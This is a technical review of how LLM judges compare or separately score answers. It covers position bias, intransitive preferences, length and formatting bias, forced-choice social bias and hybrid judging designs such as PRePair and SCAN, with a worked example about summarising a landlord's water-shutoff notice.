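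The separate scores were fine enough to distinguish almost any two answers, so coarseness can't explain why they did better on the adversarial pairs. For these judges, then, seeing the answers side by side made them more likely to prefer an attractive but wrong answer. GPT-3.5 Turbo's comparisons were less accurate than chance.

But the effect shrinks as the judge gets better. For GPT-4o, the difference is six pairs out of 319, which could easily be chance. Current judges are much stronger than any of these, so the effect may now appear only on harder material.

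Jeong and colleagues liken the problem to a job interview. An interviewer choosing between two engineers may pick the more fluent speaker, even though the other has better technical skills. When both speak equally well, seeing them together helps the interviewer choose.

The team also had a judge write out the strengths and weaknesses of both answers before choosing. Two team members then read 100 of the explanations that had led to a wrong verdict. In 64 of them, the judge had correctly described what was wrong with the answer it went on to choose, but had given the flaw too little weight. Xu and colleagues had found the opposite mismatch, with judges picking the more complete answer for the wrong reason.

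### Biases that need more than one answer

Some biases affect both methods. A judge can overrate an answer it sees alone because the answer is long or because it comes from the judge's own model or model family, a bias called self-preference. Wordy rewrites flipped 9% of the separate scores in Tripathi and colleagues' test. Comparison doesn't create these biases, but it may strengthen them. In JudgmentBench, length accounted for much of the lawyers' apparent skill. Position bias, circular preferences and choice-set effects, however, can arise only when the judge sees more than one answer.

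#### Position bias

A judge that picks whichever of two summaries comes first may be favoring either the first position or the label "A". As Li, Chu and colleagues (2024) point out in *CalibraEval*, simply swapping the two answers doesn't distinguish these biases.

In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) tested five judges on 50 pairs of identical answers. He measured position bias as the share of verdicts for the first answer minus the share for the second, so 0 means no bias and 1 means the judge always picked the first. No judge scored above 0.04.

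That is an easy test, however, because two identical texts obviously deserve a tie. On ordinary MT-Bench pairs, Soumik ran each comparison in both orders and recorded a tie if the verdicts disagreed. For Claude Sonnet 4, 32.8% of the pairs ended in ties. Some of these were ties in both orders, but the order probably decided the verdicts in many of the others.

*The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) reports a much stronger effect. Two judges, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, compared well-matched answers to 29 questions 50 times each. The answer labeled as first won most trials on 72% of questions with GPT-4o-mini and on 59% with GPT-4.1-mini, although the second figure could be due to chance.

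These figures are hard to interpret because Yagubyan also randomized the order of the answers from trial to trial. On half the questions, the judges gave the same verdict in at least 94% of trials. With a random order, a judge can be that consistent only if it nearly always picks the same text or nearly always picks the same position. If the verdicts refer to texts, the 72% is a preference for one model's answers rather than a position bias.

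#### Circular preferences

Circular preferences, also called intransitive, can arise without any randomness. Take three summaries of a long notice:

- P contains five of the facts a tenant needs and is plainly written.
- Q contains four and reads better.
- R contains three and reads best.

Suppose the judge prefers Q's style to P's and R's style to Q's, but Q omits one fact that P includes, and R omits that fact and one more. If the judge doesn't detect a difference of one fact and decides by style, but does detect a difference of two, then Q beats P and R beats Q, yet P beats R. Separate scores can't produce such a cycle, because if P scores higher than Q and Q scores higher than R, P also scores higher than R.

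Tripathi and colleagues checked two Llama 3 judges for circular preferences, in which a judge prefers answer A to B, B to C, and C to A. They found them in 10.8% of triples for the 8-billion-parameter model and 7.6% for the 70-billion-parameter model. If every verdict were a coin toss, a quarter of triples would be circular.

LLM judges have more circular preferences (A over B, B over C, but C over A) when they are weaker or when the models they compare are closer in quality. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), GPT-4 Turbo's preferences generally became more circular as the models got closer in quality. GPT-3.5 Turbo's were more circular than GPT-4 Turbo's regardless of the difference in quality. Wang and colleagues also found fewer circular preferences with GPT-4o than with Llama-3.1-8B. Step-by-step reasoning made pairwise choices both more circular and more accurate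 in their tests, so a judge with fewer circular preferences isn't always more accurate.

Some circles are simply noise. In Yagubyan's repeated trials, an average of 13.6% of verdicts on a question differed from the most common one.

#### Choice-set effects

Adding a third answer can also change how a judge orders the first two. For example, a judge might rank A, the short summary that omits the taps, above B, which mentions them, but then put B above A when a third summary that also mentions the taps is added.

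To measure this, Tripathi and colleagues had the two Llama 3 judges rank sets of three answers, then replaced one answer and checked whether the order of the other two reversed. The order reversed in 10.5% of cases for the smaller judge and 7.1% for the larger when the replaced answer came last in the prompt, and in 17.0% and 13.5% when it came first.

A third summary that mentions the taps can reasonably change the judge's choice between the other two if it reminds the judge that tenants need to know about them. Decision theorists usually treat such a reversal as a mistake because an irrelevant alternative shouldn't affect the choice, but here the alternative is relevant. Supporters of comparison hope an extra answer will expose omissions in this way, but the measured reversals don't seem to give that hope much support. The third answer contains the same information wherever it appears,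 yet the larger judge reversed its ranking of the other two almost twice as often when that answer came first.

### Forced choices about people

Comparison also affects judgments about people when there is little evidence for a choice. *To Compare, or Not to Compare* (Marcuzzi, Ning and colleagues, 2026) adapts tests of social bias to two formats. In the isolated format, the model might judge whether a school that needs a math teacher should hire Mary, and answer the same question about James in a separate prompt. In the forced-choice format, it has to pick Mary or James. Neither format gives any information about their qualifications.

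Their measure is the parity gap. In a forced choice, this is the share of choices for one group minus the share for the other. In the isolated format, it is one group's share of "yes" answers minus the other's. A gap of 0 means equal treatment, and a gap of 1 or −1 means the model always favors the same group.

The main tests of gender bias covered ten models and five sets of questions. In 48 of the 50 combinations, the gender gap was wider when the model had to choose between people than when it considered each person separately. In scenarios where one person receives something desirable, Llama 3.1 70B had a gap of 0.77 in favor of women when it had to choose, and almost none when it considered each person separately. Results for race and religion were similar, with some exceptions.

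Step-by-step reasoning widened the forced-choice gap, which fell to 0.24 when Llama 3.1 70B had to answer those scenarios directly. A "Prefer not to answer" option helped only partly. The model took it 92% of the time, but its remaining choices had a gap of 0.33. Larger models also had wider gaps on several of the tests, whereas Jeong and colleagues found that the comparative trap shrank as judges improved.

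The difference between the formats disappeared when the question contained enough information to settle the answer. An LLM judge is closer to that situation when it has the source and a clear criterion, and closer to the choice between Mary and James when it is vaguely asked which of two similar answers is better.

As with the speech judges, comparison may have exposed the bias without creating it. A model that would answer "yes" to both Mary and James when asked about each separately has a gap of zero, even if it slightly prefers one of them. Marcuzzi and colleagues therefore recommend forced choices for finding hidden biases but advise against relying on them for real decisions in ambiguous cases. Whether comparison caused the bias or revealed it makes little practical difference to someone who uses the verdicts.

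### When surface form predicts the right answer

A judge that favors certain surface features can also look accurate if the benchmark rewards them. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen and colleagues trained simple programs to guess which of two answers a benchmark labels as better. The programs could use only surface features, such as length, punctuation, formatting and the number of hedging words. Random guessing would be right half the time.

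| Benchmark | Labels the programs reproduced |
|---|---|
| MT-Bench, human votes | 67.4% |
| RewardBench | 62.4% |
| RewardBench 2 | 62.4% |
| RM-Bench | 54.7% |

RewardBench limits the length of the better answers to prevent this, but it overcorrects, so a rule that always picks the shorter answer is right on 59.7% of the pairs. RM-Bench comes closest to chance because it pairs answers in several different styles.

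These figures describe the benchmarks' labels, not the verdicts of LLM judges. They weaken the evidence that comparison beats separate scoring on such benchmarks. If comparison makes a judge more responsive to length or formatting, and those features predict the labels, the judge's accuracy will rise even if it understands the answers no better. The figures don't prove that the labels are wrong, because a longer answer may well be better.

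### Padding that looks like coverage

This problem especially affects judgments about omissions. A judge that favors longer answers will often choose the more complete one without identifying what the other lacks, but it will also choose a padded answer over a short one that contains everything the reader needs.

Soumik tested this with two kinds of pairs. In 50 pairs, the longer answer padded the shorter one to nearly three times its length without adding facts, so a judge should declare a tie or prefer the shorter one. In another 25, the shorter answer was the longer one cut to about 40% of its length, so the longer one was more complete. The preference for padding in the table is the share of verdicts for the longer answer minus the share for the shorter.

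| Judge | Preference for padding | Chose the complete answer over the cut one |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | 88% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | 100% |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | at least 88% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | 96% |

A preference for length could account for much of Gemini 2.5 Pro's perfect score on the cut answers, as its results on the padded answers show. Claude Sonnet 4's 96% is better evidence that it can recognize completeness, because the model slightly preferred shorter answers when nothing was missing. Even so, the loss of more than half the text is much easier to notice than the loss of one warning.

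Formatting may create a similar illusion, since a bulleted list can make an answer look thorough even if it leaves out the most important item. When the content was the same, four of Soumik's five judges strongly preferred Markdown to plain prose, with scores from +0.40 to +0.76 on the same scale. On a sample of 30 pairs, these judges chose the formatted version 73% to 97% of the time, compared with an average of 57% for two human readers.

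All of Soumik's tests used comparison, so they don't show that separate scoring would have been safer. The speech study by Huo and colleagues does have evidence on that. They had a speech program read aloud 149 pairs of sentences, each pair with the same intended meaning but one sentence concise and the other richer. The judges were assessing the speech, so the extra wording shouldn't have mattered much.

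| Preference for the first clip, ties as half | Average of five judges |
|---|---|
| Richer sentence against the concise one | 71% |
| Concise sentence with added silence against the concise one | 41% |
| Concise sentence spoken twice against the concise one | 46% |
| Richer sentence against the concise one with silence added to match its length | 70% |

The judges favored additional, varied content rather than length alone, since they disliked both silence and repetition. People who heard a sample of the pairs chose the richer sentence only 55% of the time, which is close to chance, and the judges showed no consistent preference for it when they scored the sentences separately. Comparison led the judges to reward extra content even though it was irrelevant to the task.

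This could hide an omission. Suppose a judge values a required fact at 1 point and each unnecessary statement at 0.3. Two summaries of the landlord's notice both give the hours. One also includes the advice about the taps. The other leaves that out but adds that a plumber is coming, that a pipe needs replacing, that the caretaker will put up a sign and that the sign will be in the hall. Those four statements are worth 1.2 points, against 1 for the advice, so the judge chooses the summary that leaves out the taps, and may do so even after detecting the omission.

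Padding can also lead a judge to report omissions that don't exist. In one of Jeong and colleagues' adversarial pairs, the instruction asked for an example that illustrates artificial intelligence. One answer described a robot vacuum cleaner that maps a room and plans its route. The other listed uses in cars, medicine and finance. GPT-3.5 Turbo preferred the list and criticized the first answer for lacking the list's "depth and variety", although the instruction asked for only one example.

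## Designs that combine comparison with independent scoring

A judge that compares answers can reward padding, while one that scores them separately often gives both the same score. Several designs combine the two methods to try to offset these weaknesses. The order of the methods matters a good deal for catching omissions.

### Analyzing first, comparing second

Jeong and colleagues, who described the comparative trap, also proposed a method for avoiding it called PRePair. The judge makes three calls for each pair. In each of the first two, it sees the instruction and a single answer, and writes a short assessment of that answer. In the last, it sees both answers and both assessments, and picks a winner. Because it has already written down its criticisms of each answer, a more attractive rival should distract it less.

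The table adds PRePair to the earlier results on the 319 adversarial pairs.

| Judge | Separate scores | Ordinary comparison | PRePair |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 52.4% | 36.1% | 54.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 78.1% | 68.0% | 78.1% |
| GPT-4 | 82.8% | 77.7% | 80.9% |
| GPT-4o | 87.8% | 85.9% | 86.2% |

The paper's headline improvement of 24.48% is an average of relative gains across six judges. The average gain in percentage points is about 11. For GPT-4o the gain is one pair out of 319, and scoring the answers separately worked slightly better than PRePair for GPT-4 and GPT-4o. On the ordinary pairs from MT-Bench, PRePair made almost no difference to GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, while GPT-4 and GPT-4o-mini each did about 3 points worse with it. PRePair therefore mainly helps weak judges on difficult pairs.

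Jeong and colleagues also ran a control in which the judge wrote the same kind of assessments with both answers in view. GPT-3.5 Turbo then got only 37.6% and GPT-4o-mini 68.7%. For these judges, the benefit came almost entirely from seeing each answer alone while assessing it, rather than from writing the assessments.

PRePair takes three calls to judge one pair of answers, while comparison alone takes one. The proportion of extra calls shrinks with more answers because the judge can reuse its assessment of each answer. Comparing every pair among seven answers takes 28 calls (7 assessments and 21 comparisons) instead of 21.

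This order of steps makes omissions harder to catch, though. The judge writes its assessment without a second answer to look at, which is when judges are worst at noticing gaps. If it writes that answer A is accurate and clear, that praise becomes evidence for A in the final decision. The judge could still notice at that point that only B mentions the taps, but it has no instruction to check.

PRePair may be better at preventing false reports of omissions. Jeong and colleagues show that, with PRePair, GPT-3.5 Turbo no longer faulted the robot-vacuum answer for lacking variety. Instead, it judged that the competing list "goes beyond the scope of the instruction" and chose the robot-vacuum answer.

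GPT-3.5 Turbo's accuracy rose to 58.3% when it used PRePair and also wrote its own criteria for each question before judging. Its accuracy was 54.2% with PRePair alone and 53.9% with the criteria alone.

### Comparing first, scoring second

The evaluation framework *SCAN* reverses the sequence. Wang and colleagues wanted the accuracy of comparison without having to compare every pair of models, so they moved the comparison to a preliminary step:

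1. Three different models answer the question.
2. The judge compares these three answers, turns their differences into criteria, and divides 100 points of weight among the criteria.
3. The judge scores a fixed baseline answer, written by GPT-4o, against the criteria.
4. The judge scores each answer under assessment from 1 to 3 on every criterion, with the baseline and its scores in view.

The judge never sees two of the assessed answers together. Wang and colleagues tested the parts of the method on 636 pairs of answers labelled with human preferences, using DeepSeek-R1 as the judge.

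| How the judge scored each answer | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One overall score | 56.9% |
| Criteria from comparing three answers by one model | 59.7% |
| Criteria from the question alone | 61.3% |
| Criteria from comparing answers by three models | 64.7% |
| The same criteria, plus the baseline answer | 69.6% |

Criteria drawn from three models' answers beat criteria drawn from the question alone by about 3 points. Criteria drawn from three answers by the same model did worse than those drawn from the question alone, which makes sense if one model's answers tend to leave out the same things.

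These differences are small, however. When Wang and colleagues changed only the order in which the judge read the three preliminary answers, the full method's accuracy ranged from 66.1% to 69.6%, with an average of 67.7% over all six orders. They consider this variation marginal, but it is as large as the gain from the preliminary comparison, and their main result uses the best order. Using four or five preliminary answers instead of three lowered accuracy to 66.2% and 64.5%, respectively.

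Some of the improvement over a single overall score may come from a finer scale, since the weighted total runs from 100 to 300. The scale can't explain the difference between the two sources of criteria, because both used it.

When there are many answers, the method needs fewer judge calls than comparing every pair. For each question, it needs four extra answers, plus one judge call to derive the criteria, one to score the baseline, and one to score each answer under assessment. With the 21 models on SCAN's leaderboard, that is 23 judge calls per question. Comparing every pair in both orders would take 420.

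#### Why named criteria suit omissions

A verdict on two answers normally doesn't record how they differ. If the judge must write the difference down as a criterion, such as "tells top-floor tenants to run their taps", it names the missing fact and can then check every answer for it, including answers outside the comparison. The experiments on listing facts from a source showed that judges handle narrow questions like this much better than "is anything missing?". A person can also read the criterion and reject it if it is false or trivial.

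*Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of how comparison can reveal what an answer left out. A user asks how to test for carbon dioxide, and the rubric awards points for saying that limewater turns milky. Two answers say so, and both get full marks. One also says that the reaction is specific to carbon dioxide, while the other adds an unneeded detail about solubility. Comparing the answers can turn the useful addition into a new criterion, which the other answer then fails.

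OnlineRubrics uses comparisons to add scoring criteria while a model is in training. For each question, the model being trained writes eight answers, and an earlier version of it writes eight more. OpenAI's o3-mini compares them in eight pairs, lists differences that the existing human-written rubric doesn't cover, and gives each new criterion a weight. After another step merges duplicates, about eight criteria remain. A cheaper judge then scores each answer alone against the enlarged rubric, and those scores become the reward.

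Rezaei and colleagues compared this with taking new criteria from single answers. The model in training was Qwen2.5-7B.

| Rubric used in training | Score on new general questions | Score on new science and math questions | AlpacaEval win rate | Win rate adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written criteria only | 61.0 | 39.2 | 46.4% | 28.0% |
| Plus criteria from single answers | 62.9 | 40.9 | 48.1% | 29.4% |
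| Plus criteria from pairs | 63.2 | 41.5 | 55.0% | 30.4% |

The plain win rate was 7 points higher with criteria drawn from pairs of answers than with criteria drawn from single answers, but only 1 point higher after adjusting for length. The scores on new questions come closest to measuring completeness, because they use human-written lists of what a good answer should contain. On those scores, the criteria from pairs had an advantage of 0.3 and 0.6 points.

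Even that small advantage may not come from comparing two answers. The single-answer version drew its criteria only from the starting model's answers, whereas the paired version also used answers from the model as it trained, so its criteria could address bad habits that developed during training. Many of the new criteria do concern such habits, for example "over-enumeration", rather than particular missing facts.

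The method requires eight comparisons and a merging step for every question, in addition to the ordinary scoring. Nobody has measured how many true omissions it turns into criteria.

#### Which gaps this route misses

The instructions in OnlineRubrics forbid the judge from using its own knowledge to add criteria that aren't based on one of the two answers. This keeps the criteria concrete, but they can't cover a fact that every answer leaves out. They may also include an invented fact unless somebody checks them against a source.

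SCAN has a less obvious gap as well. Its criteria come from differences among the preliminary answers, so the judge may pass over a fact that all three contain. Suppose each answer independently includes a required fact with probability 0.7. The chance that some of the three include it and some don't is

1 − 0.7³ − 0.3³ = 0.63.

At 0.9, the chance falls to 0.27, because all three answers usually include the fact. Better preliminary answers differ less often on important facts, so an answer that omits something basic may lose no points for it. Two features of the design reduce this problem in practice: the prompt asks for comprehensive criteria, so the judge may list shared content too, and the baseline answer gives the judge another chance to see the fact. A safer instruction would be to write criteria for everything important in any of the answers, whether or not the answers differ on it.

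### Scoring against fixed comparators

The baseline answer raised SCAN's accuracy by about 5 points, more than the preliminary comparison did. SCAN judges every answer against the same baseline, so the scores remain comparable across answers.

Lawrence, Williamson and Shelton (2025), in *Direct-Scoring NLG Evaluators Can Use Pairwise Comparisons Too*, build the whole score from fixed comparators. For each article and each quality, such as coherence, a language model writes the worst possible summary and the best possible one. It then writes three more to fill in the grades between them. The judge compares the summary under assessment with each of the five and gives the probability that it is better, similar or worse. The score is

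*s* = Σ *i* × [P(better than *i*) − P(worse than *i*)],

summed over the grades *i* from 1 to 5. A summary that is certainly better than grades 1 and 2, similar to grade 3 and worse than grades 4 and 5 gets 1 + 2 − 4 − 5 = −6. One that also beats grade 3 and is similar to grade 4 gets 1 + 2 + 3 − 5 = 1.

With Llama-3 8B as the judge, the average correlation with human ratings of summaries was 0.37, compared with 0.34 when the judge scored each summary directly. The gains were larger for dialogue (0.46 against 0.35) and stories (0.43 against 0.25). But the correlation fell from 0.46 to 0.36 on relevance, which measures whether a summary selects the important content and is the closest of these measures to a test for omissions. With Mistral 7B as the judge, the correlation on relevance rose from 0.19 to 0.33, so the evidence is mixed. Lawrence and colleagues tested only small models.

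The method needs five extra summaries for every article and quality, and it compares each summary it scores with all five. Scoring one summary on four qualities therefore takes 20 comparisons instead of 4 direct scores. The method can reuse the extra summaries to score other summaries of the same article, but each new article requires new ones.

Flaws in a fixed comparator can also affect every score. If the "best possible" summary of the landlord's notice leaves out the taps, every summary that also omits them benefits. Summaries that omit the sign in the hall may suffer if the comparator includes it, much as a correct reference summary led judges to flag sound sentences in news summaries. Because the method returns only a number, nobody can tell from the score which of these happened.

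### Comparing again when scores bunch together

Another approach is to score answers separately and compare them only when the scores don't separate them. *You're Hired* (Cao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach to select language models for a team. A small model interviews each candidate model with four questions and rates the transcript from 1 to 10. In one pool, all ten candidates scored 9 or 9.5, although their answers visibly differed in quality and the rating instructions reserved 9 and 10 for nearly flawless work.

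The system therefore shows the interviewer up to ten transcripts at once, under labels such as Candidate A and Candidate B, and has it score them against each other. For a larger pool of 32 candidates, it forms new batches three times and averages the scores. A last step puts any candidates that are still tied in a strict order.

This takes far fewer calls than comparing every pair. Ten candidates need one extra call, and 32 need at least 12 calls plus any tie-breaking. Comparing every pair of 32 candidates once would take 496 calls.

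Cao and colleagues didn't test the second round of scoring on its own, so its contribution is unknown. The best available evidence is for the whole selection process. The teams it chose from the pool of ten beat the average of randomly chosen teams in 9 of 12 settings, but those from the pool of 32 did so in only 6 of 12.

The instructions allow equal scores only when candidates are "genuinely indistinguishable", and tell the interviewer to reread the transcripts for a concrete difference, such as a missed edge case. A judge given these instructions will probably find a difference even when the candidates are equally good. For example, it could decide that one of two equally good summaries of the landlord's notice is incomplete because that summary doesn't mention the plumber. The strict ranking gives different scores even to candidates that the interviewer couldn't tell apart.

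This does no harm when a system only has to choose four candidates, because it must break ties somehow and any choice among equals is fine. But it misleads anyone who later reads 9.1 and 9.4 as a measured difference. One could test for this by putting the same transcript into a batch twice under different letters. Any gap between its two scores would be an artifact of the method.

### Training the two methods to agree

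Yang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *FairJudge*, train a judge so that its separate scores and its comparisons contradict each other less often. The training has three stages:

1. The model learns from worked examples of judging, each with a rubric, reasoning and a verdict.
2. It sees good and biased judgments of the same material, with changes to the answers' order, length or formatting, and learns to prefer the good judgments.
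3. It earns rewards when its judgments match a shared set of reference scores. A comparison earns the reward if it picks the answer with the higher reference score, and a separate score earns more the closer it is to the reference.

The trained 8-billion-parameter judge gave compatible verdicts under the two methods 65.5% of the time, compared with 60.6% for the model it started from and between 46% and 54% for the other judges in the test. Training also raised its accuracy on a separate test with human labels from 69.6% to 76.8%. Once trained, the judge needs no extra calls. The test pairs came from the same process as the training data, so agreement on unfamiliar material could be lower.

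Agreement between the two methods doesn't measure whether a judge notices omissions, because a judge that overlooks an omission under both methods is still consistent. One of Yang and colleagues' examples shows why agreement can be the wrong goal. The task was to shorten a sentence about manufacturers "all around the globe" without losing any meaning. Both answers dropped that phrase. When DeepSeek-V3 scored each answer alone, it noted the loss both times but gave one answer 6 and the other 8. When it compared them, it declared a tie and didn't mention the loss.

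Yang and colleagues present this as a failure of consistency. For omissions, the comparison's failure to mention the gap is more interesting than the conflict. Both answers had the same gap, so the judge that saw them together had no contrast to prompt it. The judge that had only the original sentence to check against found the gap in both. The tie was arguably the fairer ranking, since the answers had lost the same detail. This is a single example, but it suggests that the judge's separate notes on each answer are worth keeping even when the comparison decides the order.

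### Swapping the order

Any of these designs that shows the judge several answers together needs protection from position bias. Running each comparison in both orders and counting conflicting verdicts as ties protects against it, but doubles the number of comparisons. PRePair assesses each answer separately before comparing them, so only the comparisons need repeating, and seven answers take 49 calls instead of 28.

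Swapping the order of the answers removes the advantage of a position, but it doesn't help the judge notice more. A judge that detects the omission in 60% of pairs and otherwise picks the second answer is right in 80% of pairs if the order is random. If it sees each pair in both orders, it chooses correctly both times in 60% of pairs and contradicts itself in the other 40%. Counting those contradictions as ties worth half a point again gives 80%, but the ties show a person which pairs the judge couldn't decide. Swapping also doesn't remove biases unrelated to position, such as a preference for longer answers, because a padded answer is just as long in either position.

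Judging the answers in every order becomes impractical for longer lists. Three answers have 6 possible orders and ten have more than 3.6 million, so a system can only sample a few, as Cao and colleagues do when they form new batches. FairJudge avoids the repeated calls by varying the order during training, but the judge may still have some position bias.

### Two answers with different gaps

A made-up case shows how these parts could work together. Suppose the landlord's notice has one more line, telling tenants to keep their taps closed while the water is off. A tenant on the top floor now needs three things from a summary: the hours, the instruction to keep the taps closed, and the advice to run them afterwards. There are two answers:

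- Answer D: "The water will be off on Tuesday from 9 to 12. The caretaker will put a sign in the hall."
- Answer E: "The water will be off on Tuesday. Afterwards, run your taps for five minutes before drinking. Bottled water will be available in the hall."

D leaves out the advice about running the taps, and E leaves out the hours. Both leave out the instruction to keep the taps closed, and E includes a made-up detail about bottled water. No study has tested this exact sequence, so the results below are what one could reasonably expect from a capable judge.

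| Stage | Judge calls | Likely result | Still hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assess each answer alone against the notice | 2 | The bottled water is invented | Probably all three missing facts |
| Compare the answers in both orders and write each difference as a criterion | 2 | Four criteria: hours, running the taps, sign, bottled water | Keeping the taps closed |
| Check the criteria against the notice and the tenant's request | 1 | The judge drops the bottled water as false and the sign as unnecessary | Keeping the taps closed |
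| Check each answer for each of the two remaining criteria | 4 | D lacks the advice about running the taps, and E lacks the hours | Keeping the taps closed |
| List the needed facts from the notice and check both answers for the new one | 3 | Both lack the instruction to keep the taps closed | Anything the list leaves out |

Here the judge identifies a different gap in each answer, so a writer could fix both. An ordinary comparison would have ended with only a verdict on whether D or E was better.

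The third stage is the easiest to get wrong. If the judge keeps the sign as a criterion, it will fault E for a harmless omission. If it has no notice to check against, it may also keep the bottled water claim, and D will lose points for omitting something false.

The whole procedure takes 12 calls, while scoring the answers separately takes 2. If the judge could pick the three needed facts straight from the notice, it could find every gap in 7 calls, one to list the facts and six to check them, and the comparison would be unnecessary. The comparison is worth the extra calls when there is no source, or when the source is so long that the judge can't tell which facts belong on the list.

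Naming the gaps doesn't settle which answer is better. The earlier rubric gives 5 points for the hours and 8 for running the taps, so D gets 5/13 and E gets 8/13. Deducting 6 points for the invented bottled water lowers E's score to 2/13, and D wins.

Comparisons can help set such weights. Someone who prefers an answer with only the tap advice to one with only the hours must give the tap advice more weight. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (2026) tests this idea on 80 human raters. It uses up to eight of each rater's early choices to narrow down the weights and 4,847 further evaluations to check the results. Sometimes no set of weights fits all of a rater's choices, which shows that the rater isn't simply adding up the criteria. The paper concludes that even when some weights fit, the resulting verdicts need a separate check for errors.
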